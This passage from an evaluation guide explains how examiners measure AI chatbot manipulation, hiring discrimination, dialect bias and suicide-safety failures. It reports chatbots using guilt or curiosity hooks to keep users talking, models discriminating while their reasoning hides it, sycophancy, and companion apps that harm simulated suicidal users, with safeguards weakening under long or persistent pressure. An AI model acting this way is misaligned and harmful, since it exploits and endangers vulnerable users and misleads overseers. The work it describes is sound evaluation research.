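|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | none | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
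| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something left to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

The most common tactic was among the least effective. People stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. The hint worked by making them curious, and some of the other tactics provoked angry replies, so participants were not staying out of enjoyment. In a further experiment, needy or coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app, but the hint made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did. A company that removed only the tactics its customers dislike could therefore keep the most effective one.

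An examiner assessing the companion app that begs a lonely man to stay would want a comparison with an ordinary goodbye, which this experiment provides. Users stayed an average of 26 seconds longer when the app claimed to need them. This is evidence that the plea influences behaviour, but it falls far short of the significant harm that the EU's ban on manipulation requires.

### What experiments leave out

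Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds and supplements in their studies, so nobody could lose more than a small bonus, and they explained the deception afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz. Their results can show that a model shifts financial choices, but researchers would have to extrapolate to judge whether it could persuade someone to give up their savings.

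Consent raises a related problem, because people who know that a chatbot will try to manipulate them may behave differently. Some results from Salvi and colleagues suggest that this problem is manageable, at least for shopping. The researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and they labelled those books as sponsored. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. Researchers could probably be more open with participants than they often are.

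The people most at risk are largely missing from these samples. De Freitas and colleagues recruited adults from an online panel, with an average age in the forties. Cheng and colleagues asked about low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude children and people in crisis, and a language model playing a teenager is a poor substitute. Rare harm would be hard to detect even in a representative sample. If a tactic seriously harmed one user in 200, a group of 200 participants would include about one such person, and the researchers could not distinguish that case from chance.

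Most experiments are also much shorter than the use they are meant to represent. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika or play word games for three weeks, and notes that earlier studies of this kind lasted three to five weeks. One of them, a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, found that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more emotionally dependent on it, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026). Dependence that takes a year to develop would not appear in any of these experiments. Operators could study it, because they have long records of use and can compare users who received different versions of a product.

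Researchers also disagree about what to count. DarkBench reports sycophancy in 13% of replies, while Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with people who were in the wrong 51% of the time. Much of the difference may come from the definitions. DarkBench's graders looked for dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing beliefs, while Cheng and colleagues counted any explicit endorsement of the user's actions. A reply such as "You did what was right for you" would count under the broader definition but perhaps not under DarkBench's. Ibrahim and colleagues used a third definition, active affirmation of the user's views, whether or not the user deserved it. Before comparing two scores, an examiner should have both graders score the same few hundred conversations and read the ones they disagree on.

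## How do testers measure discrimination?

Discrimination in hiring software is easier to measure than manipulation in a chat because hiring software produces decisions that testers can count. Testers use two main designs. In an outcome comparison, they compare the rates at which a system selects real people from different groups. In a paired test, they submit two applications that differ only in one cue, such as the applicant's name, and check whether the system treats them differently.

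Paired tests and outcome comparisons can each miss discrimination that the other detects. A paired test might not flag the software that marks down employment gaps, even though it shortlists 40% of men and 28% of women. An outcome comparison might not flag software that marks down women's names, because it could still select men and women at equal rates if the women who applied were better qualified. Roughly, paired tests measure disparate treatment and outcome comparisons measure disparate impact.

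### Comparing selection rates

Testers usually summarise an outcome comparison with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. For the software above, the ratio is 28 / 40, or 0.70. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines by the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact.

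The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of applicants. For example, if an employer picks three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67, but picking one more woman would raise it to 1.

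Suppose that software selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio is 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the examiner divides it by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 26.25% (105 of 400):

z = (0.30 − 0.225) / √(0.2625 × 0.7375 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.7

If the software had no tendency to favour either sex, a gap at least this large would still appear about 9% of the time. The gap is therefore not significant at the 5% level, which requires a z-score of at least 1.96. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would be significant.

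| | 200 applicants per group | 2,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 60 and 45 | 600 and 450 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 95% confidence interval for the true ratio | 0.54 to 1.05 | 0.68 to 0.83 |

In the smaller case, the examiner can report that the ratio is below 0.8, but not that the software disadvantages women. She can't clear the software either, because the data are as consistent with a severe gap as with almost none. The guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. In the larger case, she can rule out chance as a reasonable explanation, although she can't be quite certain that the true ratio is below 0.8. She still has to find out which factor causes the gap, whether it predicts how well people do the job, and whether another method would work as well with a smaller gap.

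The four-fifths rule is often wrong when examiners use it without a significance test. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* finds that it misses many cases of real discrimination and flags many fair procedures. For example, if software has a true selection rate of 30% for each of two groups, with 200 applicants in each, chance alone will push the ratio of their observed rates below 0.8 about one time in seven. With five such groups, this happens more than half the time, because the rule compares the lowest rate with the highest.

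The examiner also has to decide which stage to measure. Under the guidelines, agencies normally look first at the whole selection process, and if that shows no disparate impact, they usually do not examine its parts separately. An employer's software could therefore shortlist too few women without the overall ratio showing it, because managers made up the difference at interview. To assess the software itself, the examiner also needs to calculate the ratio for the shortlist.

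The four-fifths rule may not remain federal policy for long. In June 2026 the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which calls the guidelines unconstitutional. It objects that they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and that the change is projected to take effect in January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the opinion did not change the statute, and a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact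 claims.

The department's worry has some basis, since a low ratio might lead an employer to favour applicants of one race. But an employer who never calculates the ratio may not notice that a useless requirement is excluding people, as the diploma requirement did in *Griggs*. The ratio is also useful outside federal enforcement, for instance under New York City's bias-audit law.

### Why fairness measures conflict

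An examiner could instead check whether the software makes mistakes equally often for each group. This standard usually conflicts with equal selection rates when the groups have different shares of qualified applicants (base rates).

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, compared with 20 in group B. The software selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

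| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Total selected | 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

The error rates are identical, but the impact ratio is 24 / 45, or 0.53. To equalise the totals, the employer could select 45 people from group B. Group B has only 20 qualified applicants, so the software would have to select at least 25 of the 80 unqualified ones, or 31%, compared with 10% in group A. The employer could instead select only 24 people from group A, but the software would then reject at least 26 of that group's 50 qualified applicants, or 52%, compared with 20% in group B.

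This is not a defect of the particular software. Any group's selection rate is given by:

selection rate = share qualified × rate for the qualified + share unqualified × rate for the unqualified

If the software selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people, but the groups have different shares of qualified people, their overall selection rates can match only if the software selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. It would then be useless for telling them apart. A third measure, the share of selected people who are qualified, also differs, at 89% in group A (40 of 45) and 67% in group B (16 of 24).

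A company could therefore choose whichever measure makes its software look best, so the examiner should ask which measure it chose before testing, and why. She should also ask how it decided who was "qualified". If that label comes from past managers' ratings and those managers underrated group B, earlier discrimination may have caused part of the difference in base rates. The software could then have equal measured error rates and still reject many people who would have done the job well.

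### Changing only the name

Paired tests avoid the problem of base rates because both applicants have the same qualifications. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen.

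Only pairs in which the two candidates receive different answers reveal anything about bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model from 2023, there were 1,396 such pairs. The White-sounding name won in 953 of them and the Black-sounding name in 443, which gives a gap of 510 / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether a split this uneven could be due to chance:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

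Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this result is far beyond chance.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. An examiner who relied on older research would expect the opposite bias. As Gao and colleagues point out, a screener that favours either group fails to treat applicants equally.

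A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but its net gap was only 3 points because most of the changes cancelled out. A model could have no gap and still reject many people who would have passed under another name. Examiners should report the number of changed decisions as well as the gap.

### How the cue and the question affect the result

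*AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that the names audits use to signal race also signal social class, and that some names signal race much more clearly than others. A model that marks down a name may be reacting partly to the class that name suggests.

Real résumés also contain many cues besides the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The 12 versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. For example, a female version might describe an "understanding" professional and a male version a "technical" one. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

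On average, every model in both roles gave men the higher salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%. To find out why, the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptive wording on 300 résumés and tested four of the models again. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of the four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of the four acting as senior experts. The descriptive wording raised it in every case. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the résumés described people, and a test that changed only names would have missed that part. But a language model generated the descriptive phrases and no human raters checked them, so the effect may be larger or smaller with real résumés.

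These results seem to contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who found that newer models mostly favoured women. But the two studies differed in their cues and in the age of most of their models, and they also measured different outputs. A model might recommend more women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them, so an examiner should test every output that the employer uses.

The form of the answer also affects the results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covers tests of hiring, lending and medical triage that used applications differing only by name. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and switching between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about as large as those of the names.

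A finding of "no bias" is informative only if the test could have detected bias. The hiring test in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* could detect a gap of roughly half a percentage point in yes-or-no decisions, so a large hidden bias is unlikely under the conditions it tested. Some testers also plant a known bias in the data to check that their method detects it. Before accepting a finding of no bias, an examiner can ask how small a gap the test could detect and whether it detected a planted bias.

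### Bias that returns in a realistic setting

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models real résumés from information technology, with the names changed to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. The models passed this test, with interview rates differing by about two percentage points or less across race and gender.

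The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text, which the researchers suspected was the cause, made little difference.

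Other changes to the prompt had hard-to-predict effects. When the researchers had the commercial models reason before answering, the racial gap disappeared. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap returned.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning discussed skills and experience and never mentioned race or gender.

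Removing applicants' names does not necessarily prevent discrimination, because the models could also infer race from a college. Applicants who listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, did better than those who listed one from Georgetown or Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, so this comparison isolates the effect of race less well than a comparison between names.

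A fairness result applies only to the configuration that testers used. The safeguard, an instruction not to discriminate, stopped working when the researchers added a few paragraphs of ordinary company text. A vendor that tests its product once with a plain prompt therefore cannot assure hundreds of employers that it will be fair once they each add their own descriptions and cut-offs. An examiner should run paired tests with the employer's actual settings, try some plausible variations, and repeat the tests when the model, prompt or selection threshold changes. Testing every combination is impractical, so the report should list the ones she tried.

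Karvonen and Marks also tried a safeguard inside the models. They found patterns of internal activity that correlated with race and gender, and set each applicant's values for those patterns to a neutral midpoint. This usually cut the gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5, although one model lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The method requires access to a model's internals, which employers don't have when they use a commercial model through an API.

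The study is limited because its scenarios mostly lacked detailed job descriptions and all of its models are now old. Gao and colleagues included the employer's name and location and found smaller racial gaps, so newer models may be less sensitive to context. But they used one fixed prompt, so their results do not show how those models would respond to a careers page or a strict cut-off.

### Dialect and open-ended chat

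A person's dialect can also reveal their background, even if they never state it. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues showed five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, pairs of tweets in African American English and in standard American English. The models linked the writers of the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. This prejudice was covert, because the prompts did not mention race.

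*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) criticises the data behind that study. The crowdworkers who "translated" the tweets into standard English often made them more formal and removed swear words. In more than 10% of the pairs, the African American English tweet contained more swearing than its translation. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to profanity or informality. This makes the estimated size of the prejudice less reliable, but it does not show that there was none.

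Most conversations with chatbots do not end in a decision, so testers have no selection rate to compare. Harvey and colleagues measured quality of service instead. They took questions that Amazon had published for its shopping assistant, Rufus, and used a rule-based tool to rewrite them in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also removed capital letters and punctuation and added typos, which produced a total of 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in those three dialects than to prompts in standard English.

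Leaving out the verb "to be", which is common in African American and Singaporean English, caused many of the errors. When a question about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 69% of the time (25 of 36) and searched for other products instead. This finding is much more useful to a developer than an overall bias score because it identifies something to fix.

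The rewritten questions may not match how speakers of these dialects type, so Harvey and colleagues treat their results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it. They consider prompts from real speakers the best option, but these cost more to collect.

Quality is harder to measure when a question has no correct answer, as with career advice. Testers can compare a number in the reply, such as a recommended salary, or have a grader score the reply's tone. The grader may be biased too, so it helps to hide cues such as the user's name and dialect before grading. Chatbots can also give different replies to the same question, so Keita and colleagues repeated some identical prompts to measure how much the answers varied. Only larger differences suggest that a cue affected the reply.

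Some differences in an AI system's answers are fair. A woman and a man who ask about chest pain may need somewhat different information, because heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women and men. For each topic, the tester has to decide in advance which differences would be justified.

The choice of cue also matters in chat. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four ways of telling a model who the user is: a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit label. The questions concerned health, salaries and legal matters. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, different cues for the same group changed the replies in ways that only partly overlapped, and the apparent bias could even reverse direction. A chatbot that passes a test using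 names may still treat people differently because of the dialect they write in.

### Getting data on protected traits

Testers can invent the applicants for a paired test, but an outcome comparison requires the traits of real people. Companies often lack this information because they never asked for it or applicants declined to give it. If the people who decline differ from those who answer, the impact ratio will be misleading.

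Some companies instead infer ethnicity from names or addresses, and the errors can hide a real gap. In the earlier example, the selection rates were 30% and 22.5%. If the two groups of applicants are equally large and the company misclassifies 20% of each group as the other, with errors unrelated to who gets selected, the measured rates will be 28.5% and 24%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so software that should have failed the four-fifths rule passes.

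The American guidelines encourage employers to collect the data. They call for records by sex, race and ethnic group, and allow large employers to keep them for a suitable sample of applicants. If an employer keeps no such records and employs unusually few people from a group, agencies may infer that its selection process has a disparate impact. Rescinding the guidelines could therefore weaken both the four-fifths rule and employers' incentive to collect the data.

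Another source of American data is about to disappear. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. These company reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so they can't be used to calculate an impact ratio. But they could show that a company employed few people from some group, which might prompt a closer look at its software.

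In the EU, data protection law has been the main obstacle, because it treats ethnicity, religion and health as especially sensitive. Sex and age are not in this category, so companies have had more freedom to compare men with women than to compare ethnic groups. Before the 2026 amendments, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias. The amendments widened this permission. According to Orrick, its conditions include replacing names with codes, controlling who has access, limiting further sharing and deleting the data promptly.

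Deleting applicants' records promptly protects them, but an examiner who arrives a year later may be unable to recalculate the selection rates from individual records. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the totals for each group, along with the software version and dates, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individual applicants.

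## How do testers find out whether protections against serious harm hold up?

Before testers can assess how a chatbot treats someone in a mental-health crisis, experts have to decide what a good reply would contain. Testers also need conversations long enough to show whether the protections last, and enough conversations to reveal rare failures that could be fatal. Most of this research concerns suicide and self-harm.

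### How clinicians write a scoring rubric

Many safety tests count how often a model refuses a dangerous request. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong measure for people in crisis, who need the chatbot to notice the danger, respond warmly, calm the situation and direct them to help. A test that counts refusals would record a bare refusal as a success, even though it does none of these things.

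For DistressBench, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, with notes on what each one called for. A language model drafted scoring criteria from the notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 criteria of their own. The rubrics contain 6,901 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A model's score is the share of the total weight it earns. For example, a rubric might require a reply to name a specific crisis line (20), ask whether the user is in immediate danger (15), acknowledge the user's feelings (10) and avoid moralising (5). A kind reply that meets only the last two criteria earns 15 of 50 points, or 30%.

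*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses one rubric, arranged as a flow chart, to rate every chatbot conversation. A grader model answers up to 35 questions, one at a time. They cover whether the chatbot detects possible suicide risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, stays supportive and is open about the limits of AI. Within each of these five areas, the questions about the most harmful behaviour come first, and the first failure determines the rating. Developers can therefore see which behaviour lowered the rating. In earlier versions, the grader received the whole rubric at once, and nobody could tell why it had chosen a rating.

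A rubric is of little use if clinicians apply it differently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations, each rated by three of six clinicians. After correction for chance, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the grader model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and had trained with it beforehand. Clinicians elsewhere may want different things from a chatbot. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they disagreed about whether to prioritize safety, engagement or cultural context.

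### How simulated users carry a conversation

In VERA-MH, a language model plays the user. It works from one of 100 personas, each with an age, a level of suicide risk, recent troubles and a tendency to speak openly or to hint. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium and 30 at low, and the other ten have no suicidal thoughts. Belli and colleagues recommend running two conversations per persona, each up to 30 turns long. The simulated user reacts to the chatbot, so it can dodge a question, reject advice or leave.

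Early versions of these simulated users were unrealistic because they wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the model to match the persona's way of writing and to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration. The clinicians in the validation study gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. In a similar test, 27 clinicians gave the simulated exchanges higher ratings, averaging 4.15 out of 5 (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*).

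Other testers use a fixed script, so that every chatbot receives the same messages and any difference in the replies comes from the chatbot. But the scripted user cannot react to those replies, so if the chatbot asks how she is coping, her next message may be about what to cook with pasta and an egg.

Both methods can miss safeguards outside the text of the reply. VERA-MH does not count pop-ups or referrals to human staff, so an operator that relies on a crisis banner could get a poor rating even if the banner works well.

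### Why a good first reply may not last

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when somebody first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

Part of the reason may be that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. After a hundred cheerful messages about homework, one worrying remark is a small part of the text, and a sudden change of tone is an unlikely continuation. Filters that check each message separately avoid this problem but can miss gradual hints. According to the primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), all the companies it discusses have at least such filters.

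The effect of a conversation's length is hard to measure because other things usually change as the conversation goes on. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots and found that concerning behaviour increased as the conversations progressed, most steeply when the simulated user had symptoms of mania or psychosis. However, the simulated user had instructions to draw out a safety failure, and the conversation ended once the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. The increase could therefore come from growing pressure as well as from length.

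Rein and colleagues found that models scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single exchanges, but the longer conversations may have been harder. They also tried to measure the decline from turn to turn, but gave up because agreement between the clinicians' labels for individual turns was only about 0.03, barely better than chance.

Peart and colleagues isolated one cause, the way people reveal distress. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, all built on the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. Each scenario has five warning signs, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well", and none is a crisis on its own. In one condition the user gives all five signs in the last message, and in the other she gives one every five turns. The researchers scored the reply at turn 21 in both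 conditions, so the conversations were equally long.

Two of the support workers set the standard for each scenario. These standards ranged from gently suggesting support to dealing with the user's safety before her task. The researchers then ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested any support, signs spread out |
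|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The figures are very low partly because the standard was demanding. In eight of the nine scenarios, the support workers expected more than a gentle suggestion, though other professionals might have accepted one. But the decline does not depend on this standard. Grok 4.3 suggested some form of support in 96% of conversations when the signs came together, compared with 31% when they were spread out. Only one support worker lowered their expectation when the signs were spread out, and only in one scenario.

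Peart and colleagues suggest the companies' written rules may explain some of the difference between models. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should share information users would want even if they haven't asked for it, while under OpenAI's, its models should never override what the user has requested. The data cannot confirm this explanation. The grader was also a Claude model, although its scores closely matched those one of the researchers gave to 80 replies.

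An experiment by Kalinich and colleagues, described by Peart and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. The researchers placed the same kinds of statement after 0 to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts, and models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they came. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) examined deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards and found that three models whose first replies were mostly safe became much less safe under persistent pressure.

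### What OpenAI reported

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which followed work with more than 170 clinicians. On a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's rules 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. Clinicians who compared the models' answers found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

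ChatGPT's 91% score comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong, so its failure rate with people who mention suicide should be lower than 9% in ordinary use. The 91% and the 95% come from different tests, so they don't show that the model does better in long conversations. OpenAI also wrote the rules and picked the cases. Its clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score above 90% is a more precise measure of compliance with OpenAI's rules than of good care.

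OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in real use, but without a starting rate, readers cannot tell how many remained. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also omits the starting rate when it reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

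In its 2026 update, OpenAI addressed the weakness that Peart and colleagues later measured. It trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation and added short notes that carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to the next. Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 after this announcement, in June and July 2026, but they used the API with no system prompt, so their 3% figure does not show how often the app would meet the standard. The figure gives OpenAI a reason to run the same comparison on the app and publish the results.

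### What independent testers found

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, by researchers at a Singapore government agency and the non-profit FAR.AI, covers products as the public used them between May and July 2026. A language model played six personas who were thinking about suicide or planning it, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The researchers collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and a grader model checked them for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide, confirming hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

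Character.AI's characters behaved harmfully at least five times in 85% to 92.5% of conversations, with the highest rate for one presented as a therapist. Grok 4.3 did so in 82.5% of conversations, Replika in 76.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.8%, GPT-5.5 in 16.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10%. When the teenage personas were thinking about suicide but not yet planning it, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 4.2 for the general assistants.

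Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. At least five harmful behaviours appeared in 65% of its conversations with personas who were thinking about suicide, and in all of those with personas who were planning it. GPT-5.5's rate fell between the same two groups, from 23.3% to 10%. Some of these changes may come from the grader, which could score more explicit conversations differently. Six experts had reviewed the definitions in the rubric, but that is a weaker check than comparing the grader's verdicts with their own.

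GPT-5.5 was among the safest products in this test, yet it almost never met the support workers' standard when warning signs were spread out. One test used the app and the other the API, but they also measured different things. The Singapore personas were openly suicidal and the grader counted harmful acts, while Peart and colleagues' user only hinted at risk and the grader checked whether the chatbot gave enough help. A chatbot can avoid doing harm and still overlook someone who needs support, so an operator that publishes only one of these results leaves out information a parent would want.

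DistressBench shows a similar gap between noticing and helping. The best of its 25 models scored 88.4% of the available weight and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' own replies scored 98.7%, although the clinicians had seen the rubric. In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps towards practical help that the clinicians had specified. Rein and colleagues read 200 of these conversations and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, so the help was usually incomplete or too generic rather than absent.

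Models scored about the same for users under 18 as for adults (70.7% and 71.0%). But the criteria did not cover whether the advice suited a child, so the similar scores are weak evidence that teenagers are equally well protected.

Longer replies also tended to score higher. The leading model's typical reply had 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a rough adjustment for length moved the leading model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or planning for safety makes a reply longer. Still, a person in crisis may not read 747 words, and a chatbot loses marks under VERA-MH's rubric for giving resources in an overwhelming way.

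### What 300 clean tests can prove

Suppose an auditor runs 300 conversations in which a user mentions suicide, and the chatbot handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If an auditor runs 300 test conversations and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the same answer. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million such conversations. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

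The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. Three hundred runs of ten scripts contain much less information than 300 different conversations, because a chatbot that handles a script well once will probably do so again. Similarly, Peart and colleagues repeated each of their nine scenarios 30 or 100 times per condition, which gives precise results for those scenarios but leaves much more doubt about others.

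The test conversations must also resemble real ones. If the users in them all state their intentions clearly, the 1% limit does not apply to a teenager who only hints at theirs. The calculation also stops being valid if the company fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 conversations until none fails, so the auditor needs new conversations after each fix.

### Finding rare cases among millions

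A system can respond well to a person in crisis only if it notices the crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.35 million people have such conversations each week.

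Suppose, for simplicity, that 0.15% of a million *conversations* involve such a risk, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

The detector raises 11,410 flags, and only one in eight is correct. A company that advertised it as "95% accurate" would be leaving out the 9,985 false alarms. If the company cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% without missing more people, about 59% of the flags would be correct, but a stricter threshold usually misses more people.

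The right balance depends on what happens after a flag. If the app only displays a hotline number, a false alarm does little harm, and it makes sense to accept many of them. Alerting a relative is much more intrusive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets adults choose someone to be notified. Automated systems and trained reviewers are both involved before the notification is sent. Human review reduces false alarms, but at five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 950 hours for every million conversations. They could also dismiss some of the 1,425 real cases.

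The 75 missed cases are harder to study because they are scattered among 988,590 unflagged conversations. That is about one in 13,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain one or none. An examiner could instead read conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, check those that users or relatives reported, and send test conversations through the live system. None gives a perfect estimate, but together they would reveal much more than a random sample of the same size.

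### When the safeguard itself does harm

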